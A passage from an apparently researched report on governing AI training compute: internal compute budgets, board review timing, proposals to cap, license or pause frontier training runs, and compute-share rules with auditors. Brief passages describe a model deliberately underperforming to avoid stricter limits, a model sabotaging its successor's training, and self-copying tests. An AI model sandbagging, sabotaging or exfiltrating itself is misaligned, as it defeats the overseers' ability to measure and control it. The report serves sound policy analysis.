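Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, summarise Weitzman's rule for choosing between them: a quota is better when the benefit of each further unit changes more steeply than its cost, and a price is better when the cost changes more steeply. For a compute limit, the benefit is the harm the company avoids and the cost is the research it gives up. By this rule, a compute limit works better if and only if the harm from one more unit of compute changes faster, as compute increases, than the value of the research done with that unit.

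Let q be the number of units the teams use in a quarter, and suppose that

value of one more unit = 12 + θ − bq

harm from one more unit = dq

θ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and only the teams know which. The best amount is (12 + θ) ÷ (b + d). The board can order 12 ÷ (b + d) units, which is the average of the best amounts, or it can set a price equal to the harm at that amount. If it sets a price, each team will buy compute until one more unit is worth no more than the price. In both cases below, b + d is 3, so the board would order 4 units. Each pair shows the amounts for θ = −2 and θ = 2.

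| Case | Best amounts | Under a fixed quantity | Under a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises quickly (d = 2, b = 1) | 3.3 or 4.7 | 4 or 4 | 2 or 6 |
| Harm rises slowly (d = 1, b = 2) | 3.3 or 4.7 | 4 or 4 | 3 or 5 |

The error under a price is d/b times the error under a quota. When harm rises quickly, teams facing a price react too strongly to their own information and miss the best amount by twice as much as they would under a quota. When harm rises slowly, they miss it by half as much.

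Baldursson and von der Fehr examine the extreme cases in a model of pollution. A tax is the best policy if damage is proportional to emissions, while tradable quotas are best if damage grows without bound once emissions pass a critical level. Someone who believes that training compute beyond some amount could produce an uncontrollable model would therefore want a quantity limit. The case for a price is stronger when the concern is ordinary waste, such as teams occupying chips that others could use better.

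Their paper also tests whether irreversible decisions change the choice between a tax and a quota, and finds almost no effect. In its two-period model, if firms can reverse their investments, a tax is better than a quota whenever the slope of marginal damage is below 1. If some firms can't, the cut-off rises only to about 1.02 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. However, the irreversible decision in the model is a firm's purchase of pollution-control equipment, and the damage depends only on current emissions, so we can infer little from the result about harm that lasts, such as the theft of a model's weights.

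An internal price also has practical weaknesses. A team that can always get more money will pay almost any price, as Kornai's firms do. Weitzman pointed out that private companies almost never allocated resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had tried this on a limited scale about a decade earlier, then returned to their traditional methods. He added that this did not prove prices inferior, because companies may exist to handle work that prices coordinate badly.

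A related problem is whether unused allowances should carry over. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, considers rules that let firms save permits for later or borrow them from future periods. In his model, where firms learn their future costs well before the regulator does, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than this flexibility. Malenko's spending account, by contrast, depends on the manager being able to save. The results differ because Malenko's overseer wants good investments over many years, while Weitzman's regulator also has to consider the damage in each period.

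Letting managers save unused compute could allow a sudden burst of use. A manager with 5 units a quarter who used only 2 in each of three quarters would have 14 available in the fourth. A board worried about rapid jumps in capability would let most unused compute expire.

### Machine hours at public supercomputers

Scientists who use large public supercomputers have worked with compute budgets for decades. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories to a small number of very large projects. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, serves a much larger group of users whose work the department supports.

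INCITE invites proposals once a year. Outside scientists judge the research, staff at the computing centres check whether the team's software can make good use of the machine, and the centres' managers decide the awards. A project can run for several years but must renew its award every year. At NERSC, officials from the department's science programmes divide most of the time among projects, and the centre keeps some in reserve.

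The winning team receives a number of node-hours, a node being one of the many computers that make up the machine. Its members decide which jobs to run and when, without a committee approving each one. The scheduling software multiplies the nodes a job uses by the hours it runs and deducts the result from the team's balance. At NERSC, users can also move a job ahead in the queue by giving up more hours for it, and the centre has deducted hours at double the normal rate for this. The award still limits the total hours a team can use.

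INCITE teams report on their progress every quarter. Both programmes can also take back some of the unused hours from projects that fall far behind and give them to others. Otherwise, parts of the machine would stand idle earlier in the year, and many teams would then try to use their hours in the last weeks, when it could not serve them all.

An AI developer could copy much of this. The scheduler measures use automatically, so the overseer does not have to rely on the spender's reports. Teams know their budget for the year and can plan their work, while the centre can still move compute hours between projects.

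The comparison fails because the limits have different purposes. Reviewers at these centres ration time on a scarce machine, so they ask whether the science is good and whether the team can use the time efficiently. They do not set the budget according to how dangerous the results might be. An AI project with excellent science and efficient software would get a large award, even though it could be one that a safety board needs to stop.

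Taking back unused hours before the end of a budget period would also do harm in a safety budget, because it encourages teams to keep computing to avoid losing their hours. That is useful when the aim is to keep a machine busy, but a board that wants less training has no reason to hurry a team that is under its limit. The board could instead let unused hours lapse at the end of the period.

Budgets are also easier to enforce at a public computing centre, because the users do not own the machine and its operators gain little if a project exceeds its award. At an AI developer, the executives who want the next model usually also control the scheduler. An internal review board would need its own access to the scheduler's records and a way to stop jobs without relying on those executives.

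### How often a board needs to meet

Weitzman observed that an organisation must follow an order until someone revises it. If the centre could adjust its orders continuously and everyone responded at once, the choice he analysed between setting prices and setting quantities would not matter. But a developer's board meets at intervals, and a lot of training can happen between meetings.

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than an H100's, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer with 100,000 such chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Three such runs could finish between quarterly board meetings.

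| Chips in use | Utilisation | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs completed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 116 days | 0 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 29 days | 3 |
| 400,000 | 40% | 7 days | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 3 days | 31 |

The calculation assumes that all the chips work on one run at a time, without breaks. Several smaller runs side by side would use the same total compute but finish at different times. The 10 per cent row is closer to RL training. In that case, the board would meet before the run ended, but a model with access to outside systems could do damage in its first week.

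Review on fixed dates is the simplest arrangement, and it suits a company that already allocates compute quarterly. Directors can prepare, and nobody has to decide whether a meeting is necessary. But the schedule doesn't adjust as the developer adds chips. If a developer quadruples its chips in a year, as OpenAI did, a board that meets quarterly will go from meeting after every three runs to meeting after every twelve. A manager who knows the dates can also start a doubtful run the day after one meeting and finish it before the next. Occasional unannounced audits, as in Harris and Raviv's procedure, would make this riskier for the manager.

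A board that schedules reviews by compute used has to meet more often as the developer adds chips. The board might release 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a time and meet before releasing more. With 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, that amount lasts 87 days, or about three months. With 400,000 chips it lasts 22 days. The board would then have to meet four times as often or release larger amounts, which would bring back the problem of unsupervised runs. To avoid leaving chips idle, it could start each review when the teams had used 80 per cent of the current amount. With the larger fleet, this would give it a little over four days to decide.

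Neither method responds to what happens during a run, but event-based review does. The board meets when a model passes a test of dangerous ability, when a team wants to give it access to outside systems, or when containment fails. Directors often have something new to learn at these moments, and a delay has option value only if new information arrives. But someone has to notice the event and report it, and research managers have reason to play down a worrying result. An embedded evaluator could report it independently.

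The board can combine the three triggers. For example, it could release 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for at most 90 days and meet when either limit is near or immediately after a listed event. The compute limit would then trigger a review when compute use grows rapidly, the time limit would trigger one for slow projects that might otherwise go unexamined for months, and the list of events would trigger one when a sudden problem arises within a run.

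The board also has to decide what happens if it misses a meeting or cannot agree. If the managers' authority continues until the board withdraws it, training continues while the board is divided. If it expires unless the board renews it, training stops at the next checkpoint, which gives the managers a strong reason to supply the information the directors are waiting for. But expiry can also stop harmless work just because a few directors are unavailable. The board could reduce this problem by applying the expiry only to runs above a stated size.

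## Proposals to cap or license single training runs

A government that wanted stricter rules for large training runs would have to decide, as a company's board would, what size counts as large and what happens when a developer wants to exceed it. Researchers have proposed capping training runs, and also licensing them, so that a large run can go ahead only after an authority approves it. Several proposals combine the two by licensing large runs and banning the very largest.

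### How a licence would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a full licensing procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Under their proposal, a coalition of countries led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

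The developer's government would report a planned run to the coalition's technical agency, with an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the agency supervised access to the training code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Training could start only after both countries' inspectors had approved it in writing. The agency would also approve in advance some small changes the developer could make during training.

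During training, the agency could monitor the run and ask for any checkpoint. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe to continue. A government that discovered an undeclared run would have to report and stop it.

The procedure requires the developer to know a run's size before it starts. This is realistic. As Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), developers plan expensive runs carefully and can calculate the FLOP from the model's design and the amount of training data.

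Making sure that the developer stops at the declared amount of compute is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests building the licence into the chips. Each chip would receive a compute budget and would shut down or slow sharply after using it, until the authority issued a new licence. A version in the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced developer might tamper with it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several more years of research.

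A developer could still split a large run into many small jobs that each stayed within a chip's budget. One remedy is for chips to attach a digital receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Anyone checking the finished model could then add up the receipts.

### Inspection above one threshold and a ban above another

In the two-threshold design, inspectors oversee every run above a lower threshold while it is in progress, and runs above a higher threshold are forbidden by default. An exception would require a large majority on an expert board and the consent of every participating government. For runs below the lower threshold, testing can wait until training ends, as long as the developer keeps the model's output away from people and vulnerable computer systems until then.

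The inspectors work for governments or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training. They can pause the run if the safety precautions look inadequate, and the developer can appeal.

The design reserves a fixed share of the run's compute for this oversight but leaves the percentage open. At 2 per cent, the run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that cost $67 million in the earlier example would reserve 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the inspectors, worth about $1.3 million. A fixed share makes it harder for a developer that is behind schedule to claim it has no compute to spare for tests. But the testing a model needs depends on what it can do, and the smallest inspected runs would get the least compute for testing. That could be too little if an unusually efficient method made one of their models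 more capable than others trained with similar compute.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that lifting the ban would not cause a sudden jump in ability. The expert board could lower them quickly if someone discovered a way to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it.

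The authority also has to decide which compute counts. The strictest method includes the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer built on and any model that generated the new model's training data. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10²³ FLOP for RL training. Each run is below the threshold, but the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds it.

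For reporting and testing thresholds, Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much. Under a ban that counted only pretraining, a developer could evade the limit by moving compute to RL training. Scher and colleagues count both stages. They also set a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of these models have published weights and nobody can prevent people from using them.

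### Why the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals: the two already described, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The last column is calculated assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
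|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |

The 10²⁵ figure is less definite than the others. Koopmanschap lists it as a ban, but in the original proposal he and his co-authors gave it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

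Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the run for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, while Aguirre's plan would not require a licence for it. GPT-4o, trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have used about 30 times the compute the agreement allows and would have needed a licence under Aguirre's plan.

The caps differ largely because they are meant to prevent different things. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before systems can automate AI research, because they fear that such systems would soon build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute automating AI research would take, and they consider setting the limit too high much more dangerous than setting it too low. They expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 methods to be safe, with some margin for better methods.

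The proposal needs a margin because the halt might last for decades. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The proposal would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods, on the grounds that the authorities would otherwise eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

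Aguirre intends his cap to prevent superintelligence and concedes that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He thinks a compute limit is too blunt to prevent human-level AI unless it is quite low, so he relies on other rules for that. Regulators would set safety standards that become stricter with risk. Companies would face strict liability for systems that combine high ability, autonomy and generality, and their leaders could face criminal charges in some cases. He would also limit how fast a trained system can run.

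Miotti has proposed caps at both extremes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. The ban was well below the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, which was already on sale. Countries would have reviewed the limit at least once a year, and Miotti expected it to fall as methods improved. Two years later, *A Narrow Path* put the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Aguirre, that plan channels all frontier development through a single international body. This may explain part of the change, because a high cap is less risky if the same body also controls everything below it.

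A low cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if it is right, a hidden site just below that size could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, though it would need about eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

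### Caps for every developer and caps for one

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP makes sense only if it applies to everyone. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have reached it in about 24 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation, if all the chips had worked on one run. A company that accepted such a cap alone would drop out of frontier development while its rivals carried on. Scher and colleagues think that even a halt by the whole US might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both the US and China that they did not enforce elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

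The same fleet would have needed about 17 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A single company could accept that cap more easily, at least until its rivals planned larger runs.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a national government could gradually introduce licences for training runs. Companies would first notify the government of their largest planned runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to proceed. Eventually the regulator would approve or reject particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from buying large numbers of advanced chips.

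A licensing system would cover every developer in the country, but the regulator would decide on each company's run separately. It could refuse a developer whose security was poor and let a more careful competitor continue. It would have no direct power over foreign rivals. Belfield suggests reaching them through an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation.

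A company's board could use much of the same procedure for runs that need its approval, without waiting for a government. A licence suits a single company better than a fixed cap because the directors can consider new evidence and rivals' progress. However, this discretion also means they may approve every run to keep up with competitors. The board would also still need a limit on total compute.

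### Whether compute should decide what is allowed

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to select models for scrutiny, but not normally to determine which safety measures a developer must take. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. None of these links is perfect, so compute is only a very crude guide to risk. It is still useful as a first filter because it is easy to measure and known before training starts.

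They conclude that regulators should base light, provisional requirements on crude measures, and save burdensome or final ones for better measures, such as tests of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act largely fits this pattern. It requires developers to test and report above 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban the run. They also think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues do the opposite, combining the strictest requirement with the lowest limit.

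A compute cap can block a harmless model while allowing a dangerous one. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. One company wants to train a weather model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another wants to train a model for breaking into computers with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The cap would block only the weather model. An exemption could allow the weather model, and Scher and colleagues include exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Restricting the hacking model would require some other test or rule.

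Supporters of caps largely accept that compute is a crude measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Belfield adds that a company may learn of a dangerous ability only after training, when someone could already steal the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests reveal only the dangers that testers think to look for. They would use broad ability tests to adjust the compute limit, with the authority lowering it if a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute.

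Heim and Koessler allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the authority can remove them if they prove unnecessary. Stronger protection against theft fits this condition well, because a developer can relax it after tests show that the model is harmless. A ban on training is harder to reconcile with the condition, because nobody can test a model that was never trained, and any evidence for lifting the ban has to come from smaller models or theory.

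Their objection is strongest against a low cap. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, so the case for their cap depends on what better methods might do at the same scale. The objection is weaker against a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. In September 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as larger than any training run so far, so no one could have tested a model near the higher limit.

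### Stopping a run after a failed test

The main alternative to a cap is a conditional pause. Developers may train models of any size until one shows a dangerous ability in an agreed test. They must then stop until they show that they can prevent the harm. The test might measure whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. To leave a margin for error, the rule could require a pause when the model completes 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability.

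Because the pause depends on a model's abilities, it could stop the small hacking model without stopping the weather model. It may also be easier to agree on, since no developer has to give up anything it already does, and support for stopping may grow when people can see what a model has done in a test. Safety researchers would get to study more capable models before the pause than they would under an early cap.

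By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model already exists, and someone may have stolen a checkpoint. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive measures. A developer that runs its own tests can make them too easy, and even an honest tester may fail to bring out an ability the model has.

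The safety margin also has to cover whatever the model could learn between tests. If inspectors tested once a week, a developer with a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would complete more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one test to the next.

A conditional pause also needs inspectors, secure access to the model and a way to stop the chips. Setting these up after a test fails would probably be too late. Treaties take years to negotiate, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will become harder to track as they spread and that governments may build secret data centres.

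Under a coordinated pause, when one developer's model fails, other developers stop their training runs too. If several companies use similar methods at a similar scale, a failure at one suggests that the others' models may also have the ability that caused it. Pausing together also gives a company less reason to hide a failure, since it won't fall behind by reporting one. But its rivals then have a reason to dispute the result, and a company that is far behind might welcome a pause that lets it catch up.

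The authority would have to decide which other runs to stop before it knew what those models could do, and it could use the amount of compute in each run to help it choose. If a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP failed a test, for example, the authority might pause every run above 10²⁶ FLOP and let each one resume after it passed the same test.

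## Proposals to fix how a developer divides its compute

A developer that has to stop a training run still has its chips, so a regulator that wants to slow AI progress also has to consider how the developer will use them instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the US government require each frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

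The AI Futures Project is a research organisation best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its staff developed the proposals, which they call tentative, in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The group thinks a high enough compute minimum for either customers or safety research would slow progress by itself. It combines the two so that companies can keep earning money while safety research grows.

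### Seventy per cent for customers

The customer share excludes a company's own use of its models, because a developer could put 70 per cent of its compute into inference and use that inference to build a stronger model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference used for training within the lab.

Even the inference a developer sells to customers could contribute to training. Another company could buy inference, use it to produce and grade training data, and send that data back to the developer. The developer could also train on records of what its customers did. AI Futures Project staff propose that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers.

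Giving 70 per cent of compute to inference would be a large change for the leading companies. OpenAI gave about half of its compute to inference in 2025, and Anthropic spent at most about a third of its compute budget on paying and free users in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic could probably sell much of the extra inference, so the rule would cost it less than one that left chips idle.

A company with fewer customers would face a tighter limit. Suppose it has a million chips and its customers need only 500,000. If customers must account for 70 per cent of the compute in use, the company can run about 714,000 chips, with 36,000 of them on capabilities. The remaining 286,000 chips stand idle unless it cuts prices to attract more business. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised the case of start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. A start-up with no customers could not train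 anything under this rule, however few chips it had.

The regulator would also have to decide whose chips count. Suppose cloud companies use another 200,000 chips to run the developer's models for their own customers. If those chips count as part of the developer's 70 per cent, a developer with a million chips of its own could use 60,000 of them for capabilities instead of 50,000.

### Publication in place of a definition of safety

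A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows far more about its projects and most projects mix the two. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. AI Futures Project staff try to avoid this judgement by counting compute towards the 25 per cent if the company publishes the resulting work. A company could also donate the compute to non-profit groups that do safety research.

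They reason that a company has little motive to spend this compute on capabilities, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors. Publication would also make flagrant breaches easy to notice.

The incentive may be weaker than this suggests, because the company has to spend the 25 per cent on something. Suppose a capabilities project would be worth 150 to the company if it kept the results secret and 30 if it published them, while a safety project of the same size would be worth 10. Publishing removes most of the capabilities project's value, but the project is still worth more to the company than the safety project. A market leader might lose by publishing, because its rivals would catch up, but a company that was behind would have less to lose.

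Full publication could also make the safety research less informative about the models companies actually use, because companies would keep their production code and newest algorithms out of the experiments to prevent leaks. As a compromise, the group would require publication of all results, and of all code except for exceptions that the auditors approve in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was made public.

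Because nobody has tried this, the safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that the government could accept the result even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it to perhaps 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capabilities progress. However, a low starting point limits the risk only if the customer share is higher in the meantime:

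| Customers, at least | Published safety research, at least | Left for capabilities | Capabilities if all the safety compute went there too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 30% |

If 70 per cent goes to customers, the worst case is the same whether the safety minimum is 5 or 25 per cent. A cautious trial would therefore start with about 90 per cent for customers and lower that figure as the safety share rose.

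The group thinks a version without compulsory publication is also competitive. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its main models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those gains. This version requires the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea of a minimum for safety work but sees obvious problems in defining what that means.

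### What the auditors would check

The auditors could work for the government or for independent organisations. They would be embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with ongoing access similar to a trusted employee's. They would check that jobs recorded as customer inference really served customers, that the company had not trained on forbidden data, and that it had published its safety work. Interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough, but AI Futures Project staff prefer to have auditors as well.

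The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. The 70 per cent rule also requires auditors to separate customers' inference from the company's own.

Small labelling errors would matter a great deal. If 7 per cent of a company's supposed customer inference were really capabilities work, the company would gain about 5 per cent of its total compute, doubling what it had for capabilities. Auditors could classify 93 of every 100 equal-sized jobs correctly and still miss this.

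A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that the only demonstrated example of such access is voluntary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has employee-level access at Anthropic, which Anthropic can withdraw. A company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict the auditors once their findings threatened a training run. Another reader pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that auditors with comprehensive access could verify even an agreement between the US and China without new technology. That argument also depends on companies being unable to send the auditors away.

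### The modelled effect of the shares

AI Futures Project staff estimated the effect with their own forecasting model. They assumed that the shares take effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which AI fully automates software engineering and a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The staff's median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. They used the median estimates of two colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for the model's other inputs.

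They also assumed that some of the safety research improves capabilities. They treated this leakage as equivalent to another 5 per cent of the company's compute, or a fifth of the safety share, which brings the capabilities total to 10 per cent. The model would give the same result for a company that used 90 per cent of its compute for customers and the rest for capabilities. If the leakage were half of the safety share, the capabilities total would be 17.5 per cent.

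In the model, the shares slow progress, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The group admits this is the opposite of what it wants. It expects the greatest danger later, when AI systems are more capable, and extra time would also be worth more then because those systems could help with safety research. The extra time probably shrinks as capabilities rise because better AI systems get more research out of each chip, so the same 5 per cent supports faster and faster progress.

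The result depends on two forecasters' judgement of a stage of AI development that nobody has observed. It is better evidence about when a constant share slows progress than about how many months that share would gain.

The government could tighten the shares as models improved. The group suggests tracking progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and adding private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A company might train its models to underperform to avoid stricter shares. Evaluators could check for this by training the model further on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to underperform.

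### Shares and fixed amounts

A limit set as a share of a company's compute also allows more computation as the company buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5 per cent of that is 85,000. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days. The table shows what would happen if the fleet quadrupled every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025.

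| Time | Fleet | Chips at 5% | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | 85,000 chips as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.7 million | 85,000 | 34 days | 5% |
| After one year | 6.8 million | 340,000 | 8.5 days | 1.25% |
| After two years | 27.2 million | 1.36 million | 2 days | 0.3% |

Even at the start, the 85,000 chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 340 days. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would ban any run that reaches that size. A company that cut its R&D share from 50 to 5 per cent would begin with a tenth of its former R&D compute, but at this rate of growth it would regain the original amount in about 20 months.

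The government could allow each company a fixed amount of compute for capabilities instead of a share of its fleet. The amount could be 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter, roughly what 85,000 chips can do in 90 days. Under a 5 per cent share, a company gains one chip for capabilities with every 20 it buys, which gives it a reason to expand that a fixed amount would not. A fixed amount can also be equal for every company, whereas 5 per cent would give OpenAI about 85,000 chips and SpaceXAI about 31,000, based on their fleets at the end of 2025.

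However, a fixed amount also becomes less strict as researchers learn to train with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves as much after a year as three times that amount did before. A constant share of a fleet that quadruples in that year achieves as much as 12 times the original amount did. AI Futures Project staff list absolute limits among the possible designs, although they chose percentages. A rule could combine the two by limiting capabilities research to 5 per cent of compute or the fixed amount, whichever is smaller.

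A share of compute suits safety research better than a fixed amount because the work grows with the company. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, an amount that became a smaller part of its total compute as the company expanded.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a related objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's plan for an agreement between the US and China. Under the plan, the two countries would pause software progress in about 2030 but keep building computing capacity. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. By that estimate, if the agreement collapsed in 2033, the acceleration would be 25 times faster than in 2030, and a process that would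 have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the acceleration would be about 600 times faster, and the same process could take less than a day.

Forethought would rather stop the building of chips and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones. It concedes that progress through more compute is probably safer in itself, because a large model can reason in a form people can read, while more efficient methods may not allow this. Software is also easier for a secret project to steal.

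Plan A includes a safeguard against the agreement collapsing. Each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because it would then lose its own data centres too.

The problem is smaller for a rule within the US, which the AI Futures Project expects would gain at most about a year unless China also slows down. But if a company suddenly raised the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 5 to 50 per cent, it would have ten times the compute for that research. By the same estimate, the research would speed up about fivefold, even if the company had bought no new chips.

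A limit on compute, whether set as a share or a fixed amount, does not restrict what researchers can work out with little compute. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project plans for 2040, one participant warned that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a compute limit also slows most algorithmic research, though an unusual discovery could still happen elsewhere.

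### A temporary pause

AI Futures Project staff would start with the simplest measure, requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers and leave any surplus idle. No company could then train a frontier model, and auditors would not have to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. But safety research that needs compute would also stop.

Companies could still stockpile training data for when the pause ends, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and would skip it if dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away.

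### A minimum age for models used in research

The government could instead leave the division of compute alone and restrict which models may help with AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, a company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and Amodei has proposed putting a waiting period into law.

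A nine-month delay has a larger effect when progress is fast. If models improve by 1 point a month on some test, the newest model a company may use for research is 9 points behind its best, and at 5 points a month it is 45 points behind. In the group's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the compute shares do at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

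The delay would also give the public access to models before companies used them for research, and it would postpone when a model could sabotage its successor's training. But auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research if these did not make the rule too easy to evade.

A reader of the AI Futures Project post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved as intended. The reader also doubted that anyone could say exactly when training ends. Developers often update models after release. If every update restarted the nine months, a company could not correct a fault in a research model without losing use of it. If updates did not count, the company could keep improving an old model under its original date.

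### A ceiling on assessed risk

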